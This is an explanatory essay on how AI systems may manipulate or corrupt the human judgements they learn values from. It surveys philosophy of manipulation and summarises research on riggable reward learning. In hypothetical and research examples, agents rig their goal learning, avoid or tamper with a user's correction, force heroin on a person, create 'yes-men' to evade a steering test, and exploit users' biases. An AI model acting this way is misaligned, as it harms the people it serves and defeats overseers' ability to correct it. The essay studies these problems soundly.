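Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover all these examples without explaining what they have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two recent responses. Robert Noggle suggests that trickery and pressure both work by getting people to make mistakes, because people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will work, and that cases only resemble typical manipulation to varying degrees.

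AI makes this harder, because many of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions. Suppose an algorithm tries out many layouts for a shopping site and keeps the ones that sell most. It could settle on tricks that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, although nobody intended them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues examine four features that a definition for AI might use, and find problems with all of them:

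- Incentive: training rewards the system for changing people. But a system may have such an incentive and never act on it, and a system with random settings could manipulate someone by pure chance.
- Intent: the system plans how its behaviour towards a person will serve its objective. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this. A definition without it, however, would include a harmful trick that the system tried once while exploring.
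- Covertness: the person does not know how the system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires this. If people know about the influence and assent to it, they call it persuasion, and if people know but don't assent, coercion. That would make the nagging teenager coercive. It is also unclear how much people must know about a system that its own designers do not fully understand.
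- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off. But making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by exploiting inertia, which may be manipulation for a good end. And nobody can say which shifts in a person's politics are harmful without taking a political position.

Even an agreed definition of manipulation would not settle the main question for a value-learning system, which is how much a judgement is worth as evidence. The definition would only classify the conduct of whoever influenced the judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her critical reflection. Her later judgements may deserve more trust than her earlier ones. Conversely, a friend who sincerely passes on a false rumour manipulates nobody but still misleads the judge who believes it.

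### Six tests and four cases

A more direct approach is to test the new judgement and the way the person came to hold it. Six tests are worth comparing:

1. Earlier approval: before the influence, the person would have approved of it and of its result.
2. Later approval: afterwards, the person approves of having changed.
3. Disclosure: the new view survives when the person learns how the influence worked.
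4. Selectivity: the same method would not have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion.
5. Independent routes: people also reach the view in other ways, without this influence.
6. Time away: the view survives a long separation from the influence.

The four cases are invented. A slaveholder reads abolitionist pamphlets and testimony from people who escaped slavery, argues back for months, and concludes that he was wrong. A lonely man goes on a retreat run by a closed sect, whose members shower him with affection, keep him short of sleep and persuade him to drop his friends. A year later he believes their leader speaks for God, and he is grateful for the isolation. Someone secretly puts a drug in a woman's food until she craves the drug. She is glad of the craving and says her life was empty before. A student goes to university to get a well-paid job, comes to love history, and gives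 up both her career plan and some of her parents' religious rules.

Most people would say the slaveholder and the student have corrected their judgement, while the sect and the drug have corrupted their victims' judgement. A good test should therefore pass the slaveholder and the student and fail the other two.

| Test | Slaveholder | Convert | Drug user | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier approval | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unclear: she wanted the degree but not this result |
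| Later approval | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disclosure | Passes | Unclear: he may see the methods as kindness | The craving passes, the gladness may not | Passes |
| Selectivity | Passes if the evidence persuaded him | Fails | Fails | Mostly passes, less so if she was following fashion |
| Independent routes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes for some of her new views |
| Time away | Probably passes | Unclear | The craving passes | Probably passes |

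Changing the details of a case would change some of these verdicts, so the reasons behind them matter more than the number of passes.

### Asking the person beforehand

If a change in judgement counts as a correction only when the person would have approved of it beforehand, the convert and the drug user fail the test, but so does the slaveholder who became an abolitionist, because the prospect would have disgusted him. The test works better when applied to the method of change instead of the result. The slaveholder might have agreed in advance to hear the best arguments against his view and accept their conclusions, whereas the convert is unlikely to have agreed to lose his sleep and his friends. But consent to a method does not settle whether it is legitimate. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) considers people who knowingly adopt a health assistant that uses effective but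 manipulative tactics, and leaves open whether that is acceptable.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a deeper doubt about asking the earlier self. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also changes their core preferences. Paul (2019) gives the example of an offer to become a vampire. A human cannot know what being a vampire is like without becoming one. Friends who have accepted can recommend it, but the change has already altered them, so it is unclear how far to trust their recommendations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* lists religious conversion and university education among the proposed real examples, so the doubt applies to the convert and the student.

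Critics reply that people can know a good deal beforehand. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has evidence about what parenthood is like. Paul answers that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. Amy Kind thinks that people can imagine unfamiliar experiences by starting from familiar ones and moving in small steps. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, other philosophers hold that testimony can be enough for a rational choice.

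Sarah Moss points out a limit to testimony. Suppose that half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one does not know whether her own chance of finding birth miraculous is 50%. Testimony about the sect has a similar flaw if it comes only from members who stayed.

Paul's argument weakens approval of a result more than approval of a method. The man on his way to the retreat cannot know what faith will feel like, but he can tell that it is a bad idea to choose a faith while short of sleep. Doctors used a similar idea when they turned off the Parkinson's patient's stimulation before asking him about his treatment.

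Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats such a decision like a choice that affects several people. The person weighs the values of their present and future selves and picks the option with the highest total. In the simplest version, with two selves, an option is worth

*w*₁ × (present self's rating) + *w*₂ × (future self's rating).

Suppose the woman would now rate a life with the drug at −5, but would rate it at +10 once she loved it. She would rate an ordinary life at 2, both now and later. If her present and future ratings each have a weight of 1, the drug totals 5 and the ordinary life totals 4, so the drug wins. To avoid this, she must give the drugged self a lower weight, and that requires some other reason to think that its rating is corrupt. Pettigrew's method can help someone choose between selves whose values are all respectable, but nobody can tell from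 the sum alone which selves those are.

### Asking the person afterwards

All four people pass the test of later approval, so it cannot distinguish between them. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" offers a more demanding version. Frankfurt noticed that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, while a willing addict is content to act on it. A system that separated craving from endorsement in this way would at least not mistake every addict's behaviour for approval.

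But the woman in the example is a willing addict. Frankfurt's critics pressed this point in the manipulation objection, arguing that anyone able to implant a desire could also implant approval of it. Frankfurt accepted this, and held that how people come to identify with their desires makes no difference to whether they act freely or are responsible. His subject was freedom, though, so one can agree that the woman acts freely and still deny that her approval is any evidence of whether the drug is good for her.

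Alfred Mele argued in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that autonomy also depends on how people came to hold their values. He imagined two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann developed her single-minded devotion to work over many years. Beth had other interests until her dean hired brainwashers, who gave her Ann's values overnight. Both women now endorse the same values, but Mele held that Beth's are not autonomous, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to assess and revise her values and left her unable to shed the new ones.

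Defenders of Frankfurt can reply that nobody chooses the upbringing that forms their first values, so Ann's history also began with causes outside her control. Mele's requirement can meet this objection because it rules out only certain ways of acquiring values and does not require people to create themselves from nothing. It clearly rules out the drug. The sect is a harder case because the convert listened, argued and thought, though in poor conditions, and whether that counts as bypassing depends on the earlier dispute about manipulation.

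Later approval is especially weak evidence when the influence comes from the system that collects it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become the user's preferences through long interaction. The system then appears to serve the user's wishes.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people before and after they change. A social network could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Approval at both times is a better sign than approval at only one. But the slaveholder and the drug user both disapprove of the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards, so a rule that uses only those two answers can't tell them apart.

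Carroll and colleagues faced the same problem in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions. In their example, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI shows them to him, he becomes a believer and always wants them. Most readers side with the earlier Bob. But when they used the same mathematics to tell a different story, the influence could seem desirable.

### When the earlier judgement is the corrupted one

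Both questions also assume that the earlier self is a sound starting point. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster used the term adaptive preferences for wants that people unconsciously adjust to fit what is available. A lack of options is enough to produce them, even without a manipulator. Elster contrasted this with deliberately learning to want less, which he considered compatible with autonomy. He suggested that a want is not suspect in this way if the person could have chosen either way.

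Martha Nussbaum thought this covered too little. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes an Indian woman who had carried bricks at a kiln for most of her life. Only men moved up to better-paid work in the trade, and she accepted this as the way things were. Someone like her may never have wanted anything else, and so may have no earlier desire to give up. Nussbaum also noted that some adaptation is healthy, as when people give up a childhood dream of becoming an opera singer. To tell healthy adaptation from unhealthy, she relied on a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, such as being healthy, having an education and holding property on equal terms with others.

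Nussbaum's critics worry that outsiders with such a list will dismiss what poor women say about their own lives. A woman who puts up with unfair pay may know how unfair it is and have judged that she would lose her job if she protested. The objection is a good reason to ask her, and to ask again after her options have improved, but we still can't assume that her first answer was uncorrupted. Kanwal and Tran concede a related limit in their own proposal, a rule that compares people with how they would have developed without the AI. The rule can limit manipulation, but it is not enough where that development already reflects discrimination or addiction.

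### Telling people how they changed

John Christman turned the requirement about history into something like a disclosure test. In his 1991 paper "Autonomy and Personal History", a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to that process. They must be able to reflect on this without self-deception or anything that impairs their reflection.

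Disclosing how people were influenced works better when they were misled than when their desires or standards were changed. A craving does not rest on reasons, so knowing its cause need not weaken it. The convert who learns that the sect plans its displays of affection may reply that kindness is worth planning. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* raises the same problem for AI with a hypothetical system that changes users' views of what counts as manipulation, so that they come to regard covert influence and induced mistakes as legitimate persuasion. Full disclosure would not change these users' minds.

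Christman's condition about impaired reflection is meant to exclude such cases, but someone has to decide what counts as impairment. The persuasion experiments are only a partial guide. *Just the Facts* found that an AI could still talk people out of conspiracy theories after disclosing its goal, but disclosing the goal does not fully disclose the method. Strandberg and colleagues told their participants about the altered answers only after the last measurement, so nobody knows how many of the new attitudes would have survived that disclosure.

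### Would the method have worked for the opposite view?

If a method would have convinced someone whether or not the conclusion was right, it gives no reason to trust that conclusion. The sect's methods are almost like this, because lack of sleep and loss of friends could probably attach the man to many different doctrines. The drug makes the woman love it whether or not it is good for her. Hanson's defence of attractive imagined worlds is weak for the same reason when someone has selected a world for its appeal.

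In experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling an AI to use only accurate claims greatly weakened its case for conspiracy theories but barely weakened its case against them. The instruction made the method more selective, though not perfectly so, which suggests that designers can improve selectivity without first deciding each question.

Moral questions are harder because nobody can check the answer in the same way. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots shifted moral judgements in a directed way. One condition was meant to make people judge acts more strictly, and another to make them more lenient. If the same kind of conversation can push judgements in either direction, a shift is little evidence of which judgement is better. Participants rated how immoral particular acts were, so the ratings may reflect attitudes to those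 acts more than general values.

The result of this test also depends on how broadly the method is described. Defenders of slavery also persuaded many readers with pamphlets, so "reading pamphlets" is not very selective. "Reading testimony about conditions on plantations and checking it" is more selective, because the facts favour one side. Any method passes if it is described narrowly enough, as reading these exact words, because the same words could not have argued for the opposite view. The test is informative only if the description also fits other uses of the method, and choosing such a description takes judgement.

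### Other routes and time away

Agreement between people who reached a view separately is better evidence than agreement between the same number of people under one influence. Suppose each person reaches the wrong view 30% of the time. Three people who judge independently will all be wrong only 2.7% of the time, but if a single cause determines all three views, they will all be wrong 30% of the time. The drug user could find any number of people who love the same drug, but they would count as one judgement because the drug shaped all their views.

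Opponents of slavery came to their view through religion, theories of natural rights and experience of being enslaved. But many societies accepted slavery for thousands of years, so counting societies would have given the wrong answer. Those societies' agreement was less independent than it looks, because the people whose opinions survive were mostly free and often benefited from slavery. We need some view about who is well placed to judge before we can treat that interest as a source of error and the suffering of enslaved people as a source of knowledge.

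AI may also make independent routes rarer. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the results less diverse. If millions of people discuss moral questions with the same model, their later agreement may reflect that model's influence.

It is easier to measure whether a change lasts once the influence has ended. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the shifts lasted for 14 days. That is long enough to rule out a passing mood, but the shifts could still fade, since persuasive effects on political attitudes in other experiments shrank by more than half within a month. Persistence also doesn't show that a change was for the better. "Wanting" for a drug can last for years after the final dose, while accurate arguments lose much of their effect simply because people forget them.

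Elster proposed a more useful test, watching what happens when circumstances change back. Someone who learned something in the city should keep the new preference after returning to the country, while someone who merely adapted will tend to adapt again. This is good evidence about the student. It is less clear for the slaveholder, who may lose his new conviction among neighbours who profit from slavery, and for a convert who leaves the sect, because his family will also try to influence him.

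### Combining the tests

Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on an AI's influence that could work together. They don't apply the limits to cases like these, but doing so shows where the combination is strong and where it is weak.

| Limit on the AI's influence | What it requires | How it handles the four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Short-term wants, goals, commitments and values must not conflict too much over time | Could pass the contented drug user and block the slaveholder, whose conscience has to fight his interests |
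| Reflective endorsement | The person's final preferences must not reject what happened | Passes all four |
| Bounded influence | Preferences must not move too far or too fast from where a comparison policy would have led | Limits the sect and the drug, but also a large moral correction |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences must not be expected to grow | Catches false claims by the sect, but excludes moral disagreement |
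| Empowerment | When the person's preferences are uncertain, the AI should favour keeping their future options open | Counts against the sect and the drug, and in favour of education |

Empowerment does best, because both corrupting influences leave the person less able to reconsider. Bounded influence depends on what the influence is compared with, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for education. They leave open how to measure their constraints and where to set the limits, and they acknowledge that deciding which changes are improvements requires further moral commitments.

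None of the six tests is enough on its own. Requiring the person to have approved of the result beforehand blocks moral learning, while requiring only their approval afterwards lets every change through. Disclosure and time away are unreliable when the influence has changed the person's standards or created a lasting craving. The best combination for these cases is disclosure, selectivity, independent routes and earlier approval of the method. The slaveholder passes all four if he would have agreed to hear the arguments, and the student passes most of them. The convert and the drug user fail at least three.

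Failing the test of later approval or of time away is still a useful warning that a judgement may be corrupted. As an invented example, suppose 95% of people with corrected judgements later approve of their change, as do 90% of people with corrupted ones. Approval is then almost no evidence that a judgement was corrected, but regret is twice as common among people with corrupted judgements, so a system should pay attention to it.

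A system could run some of these tests just by asking people questions and recording the answers, without any view about what is good, but most of those tests fail when used alone. Selectivity and independent routes do better because they bring in standards about evidence, such as which facts matter and whose experience counts. Many people with different ideas of a good life could agree that a person forming a view should have accurate information, enough sleep, access to critics and the freedom to leave. These modest standards demand less than Nussbaum's list, but they are not neutral, and a sect that values obedience above inquiry would reject them.

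A hedonist could accept all of these standards and still think the woman is better off with the drug. The standards would give the hedonist a reason not to cite her approval in support of that view, but no reason to change it.

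## How a learning system can steer the values it is supposed to learn

An AI system that learns its goal from people may also change their judgement. It has an incentive to do so whenever some answers would give it an easier goal than others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out mathematically when a learner has this incentive and what its designers could do about it.

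### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Armstrong and colleagues studied a system that learns its reward function while maximising it, and so has an incentive to influence the human feedback it learns from. They mention an algorithm that is meant to ask a user for a secret password. It indirectly earns a reward when the user types the right one, so it can increase its reward by telling the user the password.

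In their model, the system takes an action and receives an observation, and repeats this a fixed number of times. Call the complete record of actions and observations *h*. A learning process is a rule that gives each possible reward function *R* a probability once the record is complete:

*P*(*R* | *h*).

This definition is broad enough to include a system that writes down its own goal and then reads it, so Armstrong and colleagues added two conditions that proper learning should meet.

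The weaker condition is that the system cannot push the result in a direction it prefers. Reward functions can be averaged by averaging the rewards they give, so let *e*(*h*) be the average goal after record *h*, weighted by the probabilities above. A learning process is unriggable if the expected value of this average,

Σ *P*(*h* | π) *e*(*h*), summed over all records *h*,

is the same for every policy π, meaning every way of choosing actions. The same must hold from any point partway through the record. Otherwise the process is riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, explains the condition with a tossed coin that determines the goal. A system that looks at the coin goes from 50% to certainty, but it is equally likely to become certain of heads or of tails, so on average nothing has moved. If it can turn the coin to heads by hand, the average moves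 to 100%.

The stronger condition is that the goal depends only on facts about the world. Let μ be a complete description of how the world responds to the system's actions. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule *P*(*R* | μ), linking worlds to goals, such that

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | μ) *P*(μ | *h*), summed over all possible worlds μ.

The system can then act to find out which world it is in, but its actions do not change the answer. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, though some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

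A learning process can look like honest inquiry and still be riggable. In an example from the post, an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one of whom lies. It adopts a guard's answer once it is 99% sure that the guard is truthful. Suppose it is 98% sure about one guard, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide. Its best plan is to stop asking questions, or to force the guard to say "death" before the AI's confidence reaches 99%.

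### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The banker goal is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor goal gives a reward of 1. The learning rule stays the same, but its properties depend on the child's prior beliefs about the parents.

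| What the child believes | Chance of the banker goal after asking the mother | Chance after asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate 50–50 chance | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

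If the parents agree, the child can learn their shared view by asking either of them. But if the child already knows how they disagree, asking teaches the child nothing, and the child determines the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

In the case of separate chances, there is a possible world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" could be in this world or in one where both parents would say "banker". The learning rule makes the banker goal certain either way, so banker must be the correct goal in both worlds. But by the same reasoning, if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", doctor must be the correct goal in the first world. No single fact about the correct goal fits both conclusions, so the child's choice of parent affects the goal, although the child cannot tell in advance in which direction.

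### Reversing the goal at chess

That kind of influence can do harm even though the average stays the same, as a chess example shows. An agent tosses a coin to decide which side it will play. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the rewards but not the sides. The process is unriggable, because the chance that the agent's goal will be a win for white is 50% with or without the switch. But the agent will press the switch, because it will then be rewarded for losing, and it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one.

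Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The two have the same average goal after every record, so they lead to the same best behaviour. But the facts in the counterpart can be very odd. For the child who treats the parents' answers as separate chances, the correct goal in a world where both would say banker becomes one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The chess player that throws its games also has an uninfluenceable counterpart. Making a process uninfluenceable therefore ensures that the goal follows from facts, but designers still have to make sure they are the right facts.

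Neither condition protects people from a bad goal. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a hypothetical system whose goal may be to maximise its teacher's smiles, and whose actions cannot change the probability that this is its goal. The learning process is unriggable, but the system still has an incentive to drug its teacher, as Hibbard's smile machine does.

### Giving up reward with certainty

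A riggable learner may accept a loss that is certain under every goal it might adopt. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Suppose the child now loses one point for asking the mother.

| Action | Reward under the banker goal | Reward under the doctor goal | Goal the child ends up with | Reward the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
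| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point more than asking the mother, whichever goal is correct. The child still asks the mother, because a riggable learner compares 9 points under one goal with 1 point under the other.

An unriggable learner that maximises its expected reward never sacrifices reward with certainty. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if its reward functions could be relabelled so that the best policy does so. Relabelling means replacing each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages. A riggable learner may therefore behave sensibly with the goals it actually has, but the same learning process would lead it to sacrifice reward under some other set of goals.

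### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a gridworld, a small board of squares on which a simulated agent moves one step at a time. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step away and the mother two. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 under the banker goal, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor goal, and every step subtracts 0.1. Before asking anyone, the agent gives the two goals equal weight.

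They trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each move leads to, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. They took the mother's answer as the correct goal. For comparison, they trained a second kind of agent that pursues the goal the mother would name, whether or not it has asked her.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the comparison agent |
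|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate 50–50 chances | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent can already predict her answer, but its goal does not change until she gives it. It therefore walks over to ask her and loses 0.4 points on the way.

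The agent does the opposite when both parents would say doctor. Asking would leave it with a goal worth at most 1, so it doesn't ask and collects the money instead, which counts for 5 while the banker goal has half the weight. After a penalty of 0.1 for taking one step, it records a score of 4.9. Its true score is -0.1, because the mother would have said doctor and the money therefore earns it nothing.

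When the parents' answers are determined independently, the father is the better choice only because he is nearer. His answer differs from the mother's half the time, and the agent then collects something worthless by her standard. The agent's own score does not reflect this loss. It is 5.2, slightly higher than the 5.0 earned by an agent that makes the longer trip to the mother, who is the right parent to ask.

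These results follow from arithmetic on a board of 12 squares, and the researchers decided whose answer was correct. Training showed only that a simple learning algorithm finds these strategies by itself. The experiment does not measure how often a large AI system would find something similar. Avoiding questions is also a problem in other models. In the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an AI lets people switch it off because it is unsure what they want. Neth (2025) replies in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that such an AI might not value learning what people want, and that even if it did, it might not be certain of learning their actual preferences.

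### Forced heroin

Armstrong's 2016 *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* describes an AI that treats human preferences as fixed facts and still ends up changing them. The AI can only force heroin on a person or leave them alone, and it then watches how the person behaves. Someone forced to take heroin desperately seeks more, while someone left alone makes a moderate effort to avoid it.

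The AI considers simple preferences, such as strongly disliking heroin, and compound ones, such as strongly liking it if forced to take it but mildly preferring to avoid it otherwise. It assumes people act rationally on whatever preferences they have. It initially assigns a 45% probability to a strong dislike of heroin, 45% to a mild dislike, and the remaining 10% to all other preferences. Scores range from −2 to 2.

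| What the AI knows | Expected score if it forces heroin | Expected score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Only its starting beliefs | Below −1.15 | Above 1.15 |
| How people behave in both cases | 2 | 1 |

The AI makes the right choice at first. It then learns how people behave with and without heroin. If people are assumed to be rational, only the compound preference explains both patterns, and it scores forced heroin at 2 and leaving the person alone at 1. The AI therefore forces the drug on the person, and its model treats this as satisfying a preference they had all along.

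More data about behaviour cannot correct the mistake, because any behaviour looks rational if the preference behind it is complicated enough. The AI's predictions are right and only its interpretation is wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains why this difficulty is general. A system that treats people's behaviour as evidence about an intended goal never observes the goal itself, so it cannot learn from its data how the two are connected. The designer has to specify the connection, and the usual assumption that people act rationally fails for evidence the system has tampered with.

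A commenter on *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* pointed out a gap in the heroin model. The person never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on them, so their behaviour shows what they want in each situation but not which situation they would prefer. If we subtract 1,000 from every score in the branch where the AI forces heroin, the person behaves the same way, but the AI leaves them alone. The commenter also asked why desperate craving should count as evidence of great pleasure with heroin rather than great misery without it. Armstrong called this a good point and answered that his model had taken seeking heroin strongly as a sign of high reward, and that some rule for comparing the branches was needed.

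The thought experiment shows that the assumption of rationality leaves open whether an AI of this kind would force heroin on someone, and that a plausible way of settling the question gives a terrible answer. Another exchange under the post shows why a ban on creating new wants would not be the right response. If the AI gives someone a sock and they then look for another, the formal structure is the same as in the heroin case, but few people would object. Telling the two cases apart requires a view about which wants are irrational, and that view cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

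Recent theory often avoids the problem by assuming that the AI cannot influence the person's preferences. In an assistance game, a person and an AI share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in an adaptive setting, where that restriction is lifted.

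### Engineered fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong also looked for a way to detect this kind of manipulation from outside. Suppose an AI must maximise whichever goal a person agrees to. If it can change people, it could produce what he calls an engineered fanatic, a person devoted to the goal on which the AI can score highest.

Which kind of fanatic the AI tries to create depends on details that should not matter. Suppose the AI can score at most 10 if the person wants hospitals and at most 20 if the person wants monuments (the numbers are invented). It will try to make the person love monuments. If the designers add 15 points to every outcome under the hospital goal, the best available hospital score becomes 25, so the AI will try to make the person love hospitals instead. The added points would not affect an AI that cannot influence the person, because the same plan is still the best way to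 build hospitals and the probability that the person wants them is unchanged. Designers could therefore detect steering by shifting the scores in a simulation and checking whether the person's predicted values change.

This test fails if the AI turns the person into a yes-man, who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man is useful to the AI however the designers adjust the scores, because the AI can wait and then propose whichever goal scores highest. The person's predicted state is therefore the same in every version of the simulation, as it would be with an honest learner. The scores still affect what the AI later asks the yes-man to approve, so a better test would have to examine the AI's proposals as well as the person's values.

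An AI that forced heroin on someone could then use the addiction to get their agreement. In the comments on his post, Armstrong imagined the AI asking an addict whether some goal is their true one, and promising heroin for a yes. If the AI assumed the addict was answering rationally, it could use the answers to confirm any goal it chose.

### The sealed envelope

Armstrong and colleagues proposed a remedy that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an AI is told to maximise the reward described in an envelope. If someone wrote the description an hour ago, the AI can only find out what it is. If someone will write it in an hour's time, the AI can write its own first. The remedy is to tell the AI to maximise the reward that someone *would have* described in an hour's time if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still put its own description in the envelope, but this doesn't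 help it learn what the person would have written.

The general method needs a default policy, written π₀, which describes how the AI might have acted instead. For each possible world μ, the designer considers the records that the default policy would have produced and what the original learning process would have concluded from them:

*P*(*R* | μ) = Σ *P*(*h* | π₀, μ) *P*(*R* | *h*), summed over all records *h*.

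The result depends on the world and the default policy, not on what the AI actually does. In the gridworld, the comparison agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would have said if it had done that. It has no need to ask her if it can already predict her answer, and no reason to avoid asking because the answer might be unwelcome.

The remedy would also help when a system could change what its judge wants. For example, an assistant that cannot get the restaurant table its user wanted would gain nothing by talking the user into eating elsewhere, because it would still be aiming for what the user would have wanted without the persuasion.

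### What the remedy costs

Someone has to choose the default policy, and the choice can decide the result. Had the gridworld agent's default been to visit the father, his answer would have counted as correct, and the scores in two of the four cases would have been different. Even leaving the AI switched off can be a poor default, because the person might then never think about the question or might rely on a false rumour. A default under which the AI first gives people accurate information would avoid this, but designers would have to decide which information to give and in what form. Kanwal and Tran face the same difficulty, because their limit on an AI's influence depends on what they compare it with.

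The instruction to ask a parent is precise only if the system also has precise definitions of "asking" and "parent". Otherwise the system might count a recording of the mother's voice as her answer. Armstrong and colleagues link this to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a program come to refer to things in the world, but they don't solve it.

Another drawback is that the AI may disregard good reasons for changing one's mind. Suppose its research on a disease leads a patient to reject a treatment she used to want. If the research would not have happened under the default policy, the AI keeps pursuing the treatment for her. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out this drawback and a practical one, that the AI has to predict what people would have said in circumstances that never occurred. It can learn to do so if the causes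 of people's feedback work the same way in the actual and hypothetical circumstances, but the prediction may take a lot of computation.

Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to rule out rigging have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change. Another possibility is to use objectives that weigh a person's earlier and later selves against each other.

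### Planning as if the goal will never change

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an approach that leaves people free to correct the AI. In the paper's gridworld, the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user will change it to favour diamonds if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change it itself. An ordinary learner changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.

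Designers could instead have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. But if the agent foresees that the user's correction will redirect its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The approach works if the agent also plans as though its reward function will never change. It then has no reason to seek or avoid the correction, and once the user has made it, the agent gathers diamonds as intended. However, the agent prepares poorly for the change, so it may spend time moving rocks to the goal area and later have to remove them to make room for diamonds.

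The guarantee also requires the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A setting in a computer may meet this requirement, but a person's values do not, because people act on them. An AI might therefore want to change someone's values to influence what that person does. This approach thus protects the record of a person's judgement better than the judgement itself.

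The paper suggests combining the methods. The AI would learn by an uninfluenceable process, but plan as though people will never replace that process. It would then have no incentive to prevent a replacement, and people could switch to a simpler method if a badly chosen default policy caused trouble.

### Knowledge of people's biases

The forced-heroin AI went wrong because it did not account for the fact that a drug can override what a person wants. A natural fix is to teach such systems how people's behaviour departs from their values. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this fix is dangerous because a system could use what it learns about people's biases to exploit those biases as well as to correct for them.

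Behaviour alone cannot separate people's preferences from their flawed ways of pursuing them, so a system needs extra assumptions. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. People hold so many such assumptions, often without noticing, that programmers would have to add them gradually by trial and error. In the meantime, the system would have learned a lot about how people react without yet having the goal of serving them.

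Gorman and Armstrong illustrated the danger with a simulated recommender system. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. A video has five features that match the user's preferences to some degree and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Let *d* be the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *k* the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The chance that the user finishes the video is

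exp(−*d*² − *k*²),

and watching it is worth 10 − 100*d*² to the user, where zero is the value of doing something else.

In an invented example, a system chooses between two videos. The first suits the user well (*d*² = 0.05) but contains few effective tricks (*k*² = 0.7). It is worth 5 points to the user, who has a 47% chance of finishing it. The second suits the user less well (*d*² = 0.12) and exploits their weaknesses (*k*² = 0.1). It is worth −2 points to the user, who has an 80% chance of finishing it. The system recommends the second video because the user is more likely to finish it.

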